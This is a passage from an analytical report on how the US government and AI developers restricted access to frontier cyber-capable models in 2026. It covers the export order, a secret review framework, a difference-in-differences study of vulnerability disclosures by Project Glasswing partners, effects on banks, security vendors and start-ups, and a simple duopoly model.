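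OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps good tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

| Model | Restriction began | Who had access during it | Restriction ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
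| Fable 5 | 12 June, by export order | No customers | 30 June; back on sale 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June, by export order | More than 100 US institutions from 26 June | 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, at the government's request | About 20 companies | 9 July |

These restrictions were short. In 2026 outsiders lost far more time to Anthropic's own selection, which kept most organisations away from Mythos models for months. But the organisations Anthropic refused had never had the model, while the export order took away, without notice, a working tool that customers had already built into their business.

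### The rules in December 2026

The licence requirement for Fable and Mythos has not come back, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of both. Developers deal with the government under the June order and a framework that officials completed at the start of August. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the White House decided not to publish the framework, which was still unpublished in mid-October. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people briefed on the White House meetings.

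According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. It is also unclear which "trusted partners" will get early access, or whether a foreign government can be one.

During the government's 30-day review, a model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's. If so, the review would shorten the head start that a developer's staff have over everyone else. Neither Project Glasswing nor OpenAI's trusted-access programme attempted this.

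Think tanks on both the right and the left doubt that any of this is voluntary. In June, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later described the framework as voluntary "in name only". The events of June partly support this view, because any developer that declines the invitation now knows how quickly the government can issue an export order.

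That threat has a limit, though. Anthropic said that the directive applied to foreign nationals, and that Americans lost access because the company couldn't tell which customers were foreign. A developer that verified nationality could presumably keep serving Americans during a similar order. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. If many adopt them, the next order will be easier to obey, and cutting off only foreigners will cause the government fewer problems at home.

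### What changes when officials choose

Anthropic's 100-million-person test included people in any country, but in late June the first criterion was an organisation's nationality. A medium-sized American company could therefore be on the list of 100, while the operator of the German power grid could not.

Nationality fits software badly, because the people who repair widely used programs live all over the world. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, is Swedish. American companies run curl on an enormous number of machines, and they are safer when Stenberg can find its flaws first. A rule that keeps the best tools from foreigners can therefore leave American systems exposed. It makes more sense for capabilities that are useful mainly for attack, or where officials have good reason to suspect particular foreign users. (Anthropic already bars Chinese-controlled firms under its own rules.)

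National-security criteria sometimes add to the developer's criteria instead of replacing them. An applicant for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier has to satisfy both the company and the government. That reduces the chance of admitting someone dangerous, but it also means either one can hold up an honest applicant.

Because the threshold is classified, developers who don't know it can't tell customers when a new model will be available, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. But if officials published it, attackers might learn which abilities worry the government most, and developers might train models to score just below it. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide what to share.

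The European Union's arrangement is more open because the government's powers are set out in a published statute, the AI Act. RUSI points out that the Act allows the AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to help. However, these are mainly powers to inspect, and they do not give the AI Office a way to obtain early access for a European bank.

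### The case for state involvement

The best argument for giving governments a role is that access to a dangerous tool is a public matter, but a company's executives answer to shareholders. Voters can remove a government, legislators can question officials, and courts can strike down an unlawful order. A hospital that Anthropic turns away has no comparable remedy. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. While protesting against the directive, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

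Governments also know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency may have learned that a hostile state is preparing to attack water systems, or that an apparently respectable applicant is a front. It often can't share the evidence without revealing its source, but it can tell a developer which applicant to refuse or which sector to admit first.

Only a government can bind every American developer to the same export rule, whereas a company that holds a model back voluntarily can lose customers to a competitor. A government can also insist that developers supply organisations that would bring them little money. In his June order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had mostly missed these organisations in April. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate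 the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first, work that Anthropic had been doing largely on its own terms.

The American government's conduct in 2026 only weakly supports this case. Officials are accountable when people can see what they decided and why, but the government at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the government has better intelligence, but the only public evidence came from Amazon and concerned abilities that older models shared. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work, where people can see and question it. That would keep most advantages of state involvement, although the agency would still need secret intelligence for some decisions.

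### The case against

Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the August framework, while companies not invited to the August meetings didn't know what was in it. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. Even so, a developer that has read the rules can prepare a model for review months before a competitor that hasn't. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

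Because they are excluded, open-weight developers avoid a 30-day review, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

RUSI worries about the government bargaining with one company at a time. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company was poorly placed to refuse a further request. An agreed standard for all developers would give each of them a stronger basis for refusing, and would make it harder for a developer to win contracts by being more accommodating than its competitors.

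Control over access also gives Washington leverage over its allies. Nothing public shows that officials used the June order to extract a concession from Europe. Even without a threat, European governments could see that a letter from the US Commerce Department could cut off a bank in Paris from its best security tool. An ally in a trade dispute with the US would have to consider that possibility.

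The most troubling objection concerns the NSA, which spies as well as defends. An agency that gets a model 30 days before the defenders do could use it to find flaws in foreign systems and keep them secret. The NSA also takes part in the clearinghouse that decides which flaws to fix first. It reportedly kept a Windows flaw secret for more than five years before its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked, and in 2017 attackers used that tool in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, and there is no public evidence that officials have withheld one found by Mythos or GPT-5.6. But outsiders would be unlikely to see such evidence if it existed, so giving the NSA's defensive role to a separate agency would be a better safeguard than a promise not to withhold flaws.

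### What excluded countries can do

A foreign government can quickly get the best model available by signing a contract with a developer for early access. The contract can also settle which agencies may use the model and who is told about the flaws they find. But it can't oblige an American company to break American law, and the June order stopped access for paying customers everywhere. Some suppliers offer a little more protection. According to RUSI, Microsoft promised European customers in 2025 that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend services there. A lawsuit may take months, though, and the customer would probably be without the service in the meantime.

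Developers are short of computing power, so a country with spare electricity and land has more to bargain with. It could offer data centres on condition that its hospitals and banks get new models when American ones do. The developer would then lose something if it broke the agreement. Washington could still forbid the access, even if the chips were on the country's own soil, so the country would do better to include the US government in the deal. The licence requirement that Lutnick withdrew had covered re-export and transfers within a foreign country as well as export, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Few poor countries could make such an offer.

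Some governments want their own models. RUSI describes a British coalition, including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. It also describes a European Commission package to support European AI tools and infrastructure. A domestic model would be safe from a foreign export order only if the chips, cloud services and software it relies on were also safe. It would also have to keep up with American developers that spend far more. A cheaper aim is to keep enough skilled people and computing power at home to run and adapt whatever model is available, which would be useful under any of these plans.

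Open-weight models are the easiest substitute, since no government can switch off a downloaded copy. They lag several months behind the best closed models, so a country that relies on them has to defend itself with weaker tools during that time. But closed models can also involve a delay, as ENISA found when it waited three months for Mythos 5.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that adopts them to avoid depending on Washington may end up depending on Chinese companies for the next version. Many countries seem willing to accept that. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. The risk-analysis company RANE warned in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that American limits could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

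## What did early access do to firms inside and outside Project Glasswing?

Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled companies, so they never had Mythos Preview, which makes the effects of early access easier to measure. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used these companies as a comparison group in a November 2026 study of how many software flaws companies disclosed before and after Project Glasswing began.

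The average Anthropic partner in the study published 29 flaws a month in the half-year before it got access to Mythos Preview and 116 a month afterwards. But companies everywhere were publishing more. Google's threat analysts counted 5,045 disclosures worldwide in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. Models on general sale were improving too, so the partners' numbers would presumably have risen somewhat without Mythos Preview.

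### How the comparison works

Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an outcome for a group that received something and removes the change over the same period for a group that didn't. The second group's change is used to estimate what would have happened to the first group anyway. For example, if partners' disclosures tripled while excluded firms' disclosures rose by half, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling, since 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2.

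The comparison assumes that the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Project Glasswing. It doesn't matter if Microsoft publishes a hundred times as many flaws as a small router maker. Nobody can observe how disclosures would have grown without the project, so Mosk spends much of the paper on indirect checks.

The group with access consists of the twelve launch partners and IBM. The comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Mosk counts each firm's disclosures in every month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch, and estimates this equation:

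log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access + error

Here *N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month. The firm effect controls for lasting differences between firms, and the month effect for anything that affected all firms at once. Access is 1 for a launch partner from April onwards (for IBM, from May) and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the extra growth at firms with access. The logarithm expresses that growth as a proportion. Adding 1 keeps months without disclosures in the data, since zero has no logarithm.

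### The size of the rise

Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784, which means that firms with access disclosed roughly 2.19 times (e^0.784) as many flaws as they otherwise would have, a rise of about 120%. The average partner started at 29 disclosures a month, so this comes to about 36 more a month, calculated as (1 + 29.2) × 1.19. The 95% confidence interval for *β* runs from 0.38 to 1.19, or a rise of 46% to 229%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain because the group has only 13 firms.

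The estimate of 36 is also much smaller than the raw increase of 86 a month, partly because the equation gives every firm equal weight, and a few very large firms had much bigger increases in published flaws than the rest. Microsoft and Google together published about 1,260 flaws a month from June to September, two-thirds of the group's total. The Linux Foundation averaged fewer than ten a month over the same period, down from about 16 in the six months before it got access, and JPMorganChase published none at any point. Mosk estimates a rise of about 210% using Poisson regression, which gives more weight to firms with many flaws.

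| Version of the estimate | *β* | Change in disclosures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate, against 267 Chinese firms | 0.784 | +119% |
| Leaving out Anthropic itself | 0.862 | +137% |
| Allowing the partners their own upward trend | 0.687 | +99% |
| Separating out access to Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% |
| Poisson regression | 1.136 | +211% |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
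| Placebo: pretending the launch was in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% |

The placebo test shows no rise in 2025, which is reassuring because a rise would probably have appeared if large American firms always pulled ahead of Chinese ones in spring, or if the method produced spurious effects. Mosk also finds no clear divergence in the months before partners got the model, and the estimate stays between 0.691 and 0.872 when any one partner is left out.

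### Mythos Preview or American AI in general?

A placebo test set in 2025 can't rule out that something else changed in the spring of 2026. Chinese firms were barred from all of Anthropic's models and couldn't use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month. The main estimate may therefore include the benefit of American AI that any American firm could buy.

Mosk tests part of this by separating out the period from February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The effect of Mythos Preview then falls to 63%. That estimate may be too low, because it attributes March's rise to Opus 4.6 even though the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

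The comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms addresses the problem more directly, because companies such as Adobe, Intel and SAP could buy the same public models as the partners. Here the estimated rise is only 40%, with a rough 95% range from a 5% fall to a 107% rise. Mosk had to stop this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined Project Glasswing when it expanded on 2 June.

The early cut-off in the non-Chinese comparison explains much of the gap between 40% and 120%. The effect measured against Chinese firms also started small. Relative to a February baseline, the monthly estimates were 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of access and later reached 1.06. The non-Chinese comparison therefore supports a moderate effect in the spring, but it can't confirm the larger one that followed.

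Some of the 26 may also have had Mythos Preview all along. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations in April without naming them, and Cloudflare, which is among the 26, was using the model by May. Oracle matters more because it publishes so many flaws. Its monthly disclosures rose from 28 before the launch to 67 in April and May, then to about 719 from June to September, more than Microsoft or Google. Oracle may have been one of the unnamed organisations, joined in June or done well with other models. If firms in the comparison group were finding more flaws because they had undisclosed access to Mythos Preview, the 40% figure is too low.

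Anthropic also didn't choose its partners at random. They make some of the most widely used software in the world and employ large security teams. Along with the model, they received usage credits, tools and contact with each other, and some put far more engineers on the work. Mosk's estimate combines the effects of the model, this support and the extra engineers at unusually capable firms, so it isn't a good guide to the results a hospital or a small software company would get.

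### Chinese firms as a yardstick

Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. These rules don't bias the comparison if they affected Chinese firms equally before and after April. But if officials had started withholding flaws from publication after the launch, Chinese disclosures would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, and early access would look more valuable than it was.

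Mosk looks for signs that the Chinese authorities suppressed reports of flaws and finds none. The number of flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month. The share published through independent bodies, which don't need the vendor's cooperation, should have risen if the authorities had clamped down on vendors, but it fell from 63% to 61%. The number of independent researchers credited with finding flaws in Chinese products rose from 50 to 57 a month. These figures can't rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

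The small size of the Chinese firms is another problem. They publish an average of 0.6 flaws a month, and adding 1 before taking the logarithm dampens growth at such small firms. Going from 0.5 flaws to 1 and going from 30 to 60 are both doublings, but the logged figure rises much more in the second case. A worldwide boom could therefore look partly like an effect of access. When Mosk keeps only the 27 larger Chinese technology firms, the estimated rise is about 90%, so this problem may inflate the main estimate a little but doesn't account for it.

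### Which flaws, and who found them

The increase in partners' disclosures included serious flaws. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose about two and a half times, or by about 23 a month at an average partner. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit over the network without a password roughly doubled.

Mosk finds that the partners' discoveries of flaws that are harder for AI to confirm also about doubled. Memory errors such as buffer overflows are easy for a model to confirm because the program crashes. A missing permission check is harder to confirm because the model has to understand who is supposed to be allowed to do what.

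The partners don't seem to have been clearing out old reports either. Clearing a backlog would have produced longer waits between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw, but the median wait fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days hardly changed. Mosk points out that a vendor may reserve a number only when its fix is ready, so the shorter wait doesn't prove that firms got faster.

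The evidence on who found the flaws is more mixed.

| Who found the flaw | Per partner each month, before access | After access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's own staff | 3.9 | 31.9 |
| Outsiders | 17.9 | 54.0 |
| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 |
| All | 29.2 | 115.5 |

Flaws found by the firms' own staff rose eightfold, from about 4 a month to 32. Mosk calls this the most direct evidence that the model produced new information inside the firms, and it is hard to think of another explanation for so large a jump. But staff finds make up only about a third of the total increase. Outsiders contributed more, and most of them didn't have Mythos Preview. A few probably did, since Mosk counts a Google employee who finds a flaw in a Microsoft product as an outsider. But most of the extra outside reports came from people whom no vendor had credited in 2024, and who may well have been newcomers using public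 models. The staff finds are therefore better evidence for the value of early access than the headline 120%.

### Repair speed

Mosk tests whether Mythos Preview gave the partners so much work that they fixed flaws more slowly. The test uses records from the Zero Day Initiative, which logs when it reports each flaw to a vendor and publishes an advisory once the vendor has shipped a fix. The partners seem to have become somewhat faster relative to other vendors, but the estimate is too noisy to be sure. A slowdown of more than about 13% can be ruled out.

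Mosk also checks how quickly Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, passed on fixes for flaws in the partners' code. The median time stayed at one day.

Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A company could fix every published flaw on time while thousands of unpublished ones waited, and these data would show no problem. The results show that outsiders' reports and published flaws weren't handled more slowly, but they are little evidence of whether partners could keep up with everything the model found.

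### Outside researchers moved elsewhere

When a vendor's staff get a much better tool, the outsiders who search its code for bug bounties have fewer flaws left to find. Mosk follows 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had found at least one flaw published in 2024, and compares them by how much of their work that year was on the partners' code.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than they would have if they had followed the trend among researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese vendors. Their chance of finding any flaw in a given month didn't change, so they seem to have switched targets instead of giving up.

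The 57% decline amounts to few flaws per person, since most of these researchers find very few. Mosk estimates the loss at about one flaw every two years for each of the 981 who had done more than half their 2024 work on the partners' code. Project Glasswing probably didn't cause the whole decline, because the monthly estimates are imprecise and these researchers were already moving away from the partners' products during 2025. The 57% is also a relative figure, and outside reports to the partners tripled overall because newcomers more than replaced the specialists who left.

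Firms outside Project Glasswing benefited modestly because experienced researchers spent more time on their products, and the firms didn't have to pay for Mythos Preview to get that help. They did have to check the researchers' reports and fix the bugs. Mosk thinks changes in bug bounties suggest lower returns for researchers, but the study has no payment data, so it can't show whether they earned less.

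The switch also makes the advantage of having access look smaller, because each flaw that a displaced researcher finds in an excluded firm's product adds to the comparison group's total. The effect on the main estimate is probably slight, since few of these researchers work on Chinese products. It matters more for the 40% estimate, because these researchers would naturally turn to vendors like the 26 large non-Chinese firms.

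### Attackers

Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, so doubling disclosures could have made the partners' customers less safe. Mosk checks this using two catalogues of flaws known to have been used in real attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. The share already under attack on the day of publication fell by about 70%.

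Both before and after the launch, the partners together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. That is 1.9% of 344 monthly disclosures. If disclosures rise by two-thirds to 573 and the 6.5 stays the same, the share drops to 1.1% without any attack being prevented. Mosk calls this dilution. A lower share therefore doesn't show that the partners had started beating attackers to the flaws.

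Companies often learn of a flaw because someone is already using it against their customers. Flaws that staff find by scanning code are, almost by definition, not discovered this way, so more scanning lowers the share of known flaws under attack even if attackers carry on as before.

The unchanged number is still mildly good news, because thousands of people could read about the extra flaws and attackers mostly left them alone. Researchers published demonstration attacks for these flaws at about the usual rate, and a standard forecasting system rated them as dangerous as earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable targets. That may not last, because models can now cheaply turn a published fix into a working attack.

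The count is imprecise as well. The 95% range for flaws exploited within three months runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The count also covers only flaws published up to May, before most of the rise in disclosures. The 13 firms disclosed about 340 flaws a month before the launch, 670 in April and May, and 1,900 from June to September.

Figures for the later months are mixed. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports on an analysis by Cisco's security research unit. Microsoft's monthly release covered about 100 flaws before June and 1,415 in October, but attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 by the time of the release. That is encouraging, though the count excludes attacks that began afterward.

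VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that it traced to AI tools in the first half of the year, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for flaws in general. If the same rate applied to the extra flaws that the partners have published each month since June, attackers would exploit about 20 more flaws a month. Attackers have also become quicker. According to Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws, but almost none of them get*, half of the flaws that attackers exploit are now first attacked within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier.

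Mosk thinks any real drop in attacks on the partners would take time to appear. Attackers had probably developed exploits for most of the flaws they used between April and September before the launch. The partners also have only about four flaws a month that are already under attack when they are published, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year.

### Flaws found, published and repaired

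Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) found that notable organisations published around 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. This agrees with Mosk's finding that serious flaws rose along with the total, though both counts draw on the same public CVE records. Epoch AI didn't compare organisations with and without access, and it notes that OpenAI had a similar effort under way with Daybreak. Its count is therefore good evidence of a surge but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview caused it.

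Anthropic reported on 22 May that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, an average of 200 each. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. By contrast, the 13 firms in Mosk's study published only about 1,350 flaws of all severities in April and May combined.

These numbers can both be right. Anthropic's count included flaws that partners had found but not yet repaired or announced, and it covered about four times as many organisations. But outsiders can't check the 10,000. If the partners overrated severity as often as Mythos Preview did in open-source code, where reviewers upheld 62% of its ratings, about 6,200 of the flaws would be serious, still far more than the partners had published.

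Public records can miss many of the bugs a company finds through early access. By May, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them serious. Yet in Mosk's data, it published no flaws in April or May and only about one a month after that, probably because it runs most of the affected software on its own machines and can fix bugs without telling customers to install anything. A study based on disclosures will therefore understate what early access did for cloud companies and banks, and will work best for companies that ship software to others.

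Changes in disclosure rules will also affect future counts. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that from January 2027 maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before the company publishes it. Some serious flaws that Anthropic had reported more than 90 days earlier were still secret then. The new deadline could increase disclosures in early 2027 even if nobody finds more flaws than before. Anthropic says it made the change because different models increasingly find the same bugs. If so, attackers with good models would have found some of the partners' flaws too, which makes finding them first more valuable.

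Mosk can observe when a vendor or Linux distribution ships a repair but not when a business installs it. Businesses may even be installing repairs more slowly, because Microsoft's monthly releases now cover many times as many flaws and require more testing. Given this uncertainty and the backlog of open-source reports in Anthropic's ledger, the rise in disclosures may not mean an equal rise in safety.

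### The gap between American and Chinese firms

Chinese firms as a group went from 157 disclosures a month in the half-year before the launch to 193 in the half-year after, a rise of 23%, while the average partner's total quadrupled. Mosk concludes that the partners roughly doubled the hidden flaws they removed from their software relative to Chinese firms, and compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control imposed by a private company. The claim of doubling assumes that the extra disclosures were repairs, which seems fair for flaws published with a fix. The Opus 4.6 test suggests that some of the gap comes from the wider ban on American models rather than from Project Glasswing.

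The gap could harm people outside China. Five companies account for about two-thirds of the Chinese flaws in the study, and most of them make routers or other network equipment. A Tenda router in a European flat is as exposed as one in Shenzhen. Attackers take over such devices in large numbers and use them against other targets, which can include American companies. Anthropic may still have been right to exclude Chinese firms, since including them risked giving an attack tool to a rival state, but the exclusion left a lot of ordinary equipment with weaker protection.

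It is too early to say how long the gap will last. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, so Chinese firms had a much stronger model for only the last month of Mosk's data. Their disclosures over the following months should show how much of their disadvantage came from lacking a good model and how much from starting late.

None of these figures measures sales, profits or market share, and neither Epoch AI nor Anthropic reported business results for the partners. A partner that published twice as many flaws may have won customers who value thorough repairs, or lost customers who took the long list as a sign of bad software. It also had to pay engineers to fix the flaws.

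## How does selective release change competition?

Selective release can favour the firms a developer chooses as partners, because a firm with a better tool may be able to win customers from its competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview in April 2026, while many competing security vendors did not. Developers can also compete with their own customers, because they now sell finished products as well as models. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code, a programming tool, and supplies the models behind other companies' programming tools. This competition gives a developer its own reason to refuse a customer access.

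### How access helps one customer against another

Access to a selectively released model can lower a firm's costs. The research firm Forrester's *Project Glasswing: The 10 Consequences Nobody's Writing About Yet* puts the price of a traditional penetration test at $20,000 to $120,000, which reflects how few people could find the flaws. A testing firm whose model finds them quickly can charge less than its competitors or keep the savings as profit. Forrester expected the price of finding flaws to fall and spending to shift to fixing them.

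A firm with access may also be able to sell something its competitors can't. Since August, for example, Palo Alto Networks has offered assessments that use Mythos 5. Forrester thought the first services firm to build a business interpreting Mythos's findings and fixing the flaws would take the profit that penetration testing lost. It estimated that the firm would have about 18 months to set prices and buyers' expectations before the service became a commodity.

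Being chosen also helps a firm's reputation. Buyers can't easily judge how secure a product is, so they may take the developer's choice as a sign of quality. Tanium, which sells software for managing a company's computers, offers demonstrations of its product under a headline announcing that it has tested Mythos on its own systems. BT was the first British company to confirm that it had joined, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026). The Comcast employees who wrote for Aspen Digital warned that privileged access within a sector would shape customers' decisions. The benefit to reputation shrinks as more firms are chosen, though, and by June about 200 organisations had been.

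Finally, a firm that builds the model into its product first can sign up customers before its rivals have an equivalent. Those customers train staff and build routines around the product, which makes them reluctant to switch. A head start of a few months can therefore bring in business that lasts for years, even if the firm's lead in skill fades.

### Security vendors

Investors at first seemed to treat selection as good news. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks jumped on 7 April, the day of the announcement, and CrowdStrike had its best day in over six months, according to Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge*. Two days later security shares fell sharply while the wider market rose. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* gives these figures:

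| Company | Named launch partner | Share price, 9 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Palo Alto Networks | Yes | −3.9% |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | −7.5% |
| SentinelOne | No | −5.4% |
| Cloudflare | No, but using the model by May | −8.6% |
| Zscaler | No | −11.4% |

Shares in the two launch partners fell by an average of 5.7%, and shares in the other three companies by an average of 8.5%. The difference is consistent with a small benefit from being chosen, but five companies are far too few to establish one. CrowdStrike fell further than SentinelOne, which sells similar products. Analysts had also recently disagreed about whether AI would help or hurt Zscaler.

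The prices also reflect two pieces of news at once. Investors learned that a model could do some of what security companies charge for, which might hurt all of them, and they learned which companies would have it first. An event study can help separate such effects by estimating how each share normally moves with the market, subtracting that from its actual movement, and comparing what remains across groups of firms. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) did this for AI news in early 2026, using eight vendors of older technology services, sixteen financial firms that rely heavily on older systems, and seven control firms. The clearest pattern came around news on 24 February, and the results suggested that investors were distinguishing between business models instead of selling everything.

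Nobody seems to have published a similar study of Project Glasswing that compares the named partners with close competitors. Such a study would be worth doing, although it would measure what investors expected rather than what customers bought. In June, Axios suggested watching whether firms with access would build products that others couldn't match. Vendors have since launched products but haven't published figures that would answer this, such as how often they win contracts against competitors without access.

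### Banks

JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named in April, and some banks without access to Mythos asked whether it had received an unfair advantage. Those banks were likely to raise the question with the US Treasury, according to *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, Reuters, 2026). JPMorganChase declined to comment.

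JPMorganChase probably had only a short lead, if any, over its largest American competitors. A source told Reuters that Bank of America had been part of the project from the start. By 21 April, the heads of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had confirmed that their banks had access, and Citigroup was reportedly running internal tests. The public list of partners therefore made JPMorganChase look more favoured than it was, though that appearance may still have benefited the bank.

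European banks waited longer than sources had predicted in April. On 19 May, Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that no European institution appeared to be in the group. It also reported that the US government had intervened because it worried about the capability spreading overseas, so Anthropic may not have been free to admit European banks.

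OpenAI saw an opportunity and offered European banks GPT-5.5 for testing systems, analysing code and simulating attacks. Payment Expert called GPT-5.5 a close replacement for Mythos. That overstated its ability to build exploits, where Mythos Preview scored much higher, but a bank that mainly wanted to find and fix its own flaws may not have lost much by using GPT-5.5.

Not every excluded bank objected. Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, said everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now. His support for the limit is somewhat more credible because his bank stood to gain from wider access, although a bank's chief executive also has reason to sound calm about a security threat.

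The effect of early access on competition between banks is unclear. Few people consider the quality of a bank's code when choosing one, unless the bank has suffered a breach. A partner bank prevented a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but that sum makes little difference to a large bank's profits. Banks could benefit more from repairing or replacing old systems at lower cost, but none has published such savings or shown that it gained customers through early access.

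### Start-ups

Simulint's *Would Palo Alto Exist in a Glasswing World?* argues from a small vendor's perspective that if the dominant firms always get new capabilities first, they will shape the direction of the whole field, and fewer unusual ideas will be tried. Its example is Palo Alto Networks, a newcomer in the late 2000s that challenged established companies with a new way of inspecting network traffic. ABI Research, a technology analyst firm, thinks that giving the model to the largest companies was practical, because they can deal with the threats that would affect the most people, but that it also adds to their market power.

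Simulint has a stake in the argument, and its historical example is imperfect because the young Palo Alto Networks didn't need a supplier's permission to try its idea. But if the best ideas now depend on a restricted model, newcomers today are worse off than Palo Alto Networks was.

Delay can also hurt a start-up more than a large company. An established vendor can rely on income from existing contracts for six months, roughly the time from Anthropic's April announcement to its October applications. A start-up with enough money for 18 months would spend a third of it waiting. It would also need different permissions, because it has little old code to defend and mostly wants to build the model into a product to sell. Anthropic's rules limited that use even for approved users.

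Start-ups weren't shut out completely. XBOW, a young company that sells automated security testing, tried Mythos Preview early enough for Anthropic to quote its results in May. Others could apply to OpenAI. The claim that selective release keeps newcomers out is plausible but untested. There don't seem to be any figures on whether security start-ups without Mythos raised less money, closed more often or lost more sales than those with it.

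### An example with two firms

A simple model of two competing firms, a duopoly, can show who gains and who loses. Suppose both firms make the same product, and its price is 160 minus their total output. Each unit costs either firm 100 to make. Each firm chooses the output that maximises its profit, given what the other produces.

If firm 1 has unit cost *c*₁ and firm 2 has unit cost *c*₂, firm 1's profit is (160 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *c*₁) × *q*₁, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their outputs. Its best choice is *q*₁ = (160 − *c*₁ − *q*₂) ÷ 2. Firm 2 has a matching rule, and solving the two together gives:

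*q*₁ = (160 − 2*c*₁ + *c*₂) ÷ 3

At this output, firm 1's profit on each unit equals the number of units it sells, so its total profit is *q*₁ squared. If both firms have a unit cost of 100, each sells 20 units at a price of 120 and earns 400. Now suppose access to a new AI model cuts a firm's unit cost to 88.

| Who has access | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
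| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 20 and 20 | 120 | 400 | 400 |
| Firm 1 only | 28 and 16 | 116 | 784 | 256 |
| Both | 24 and 24 | 112 | 576 | 576 |

If only firm 1 has access, it nearly doubles its profit. Firm 2 loses 144 even though its own costs haven't changed, because firm 1 expands and pushes down the price. Customers pay 4 less than before, so selective access helps them. But they would save 8 if both firms had access.

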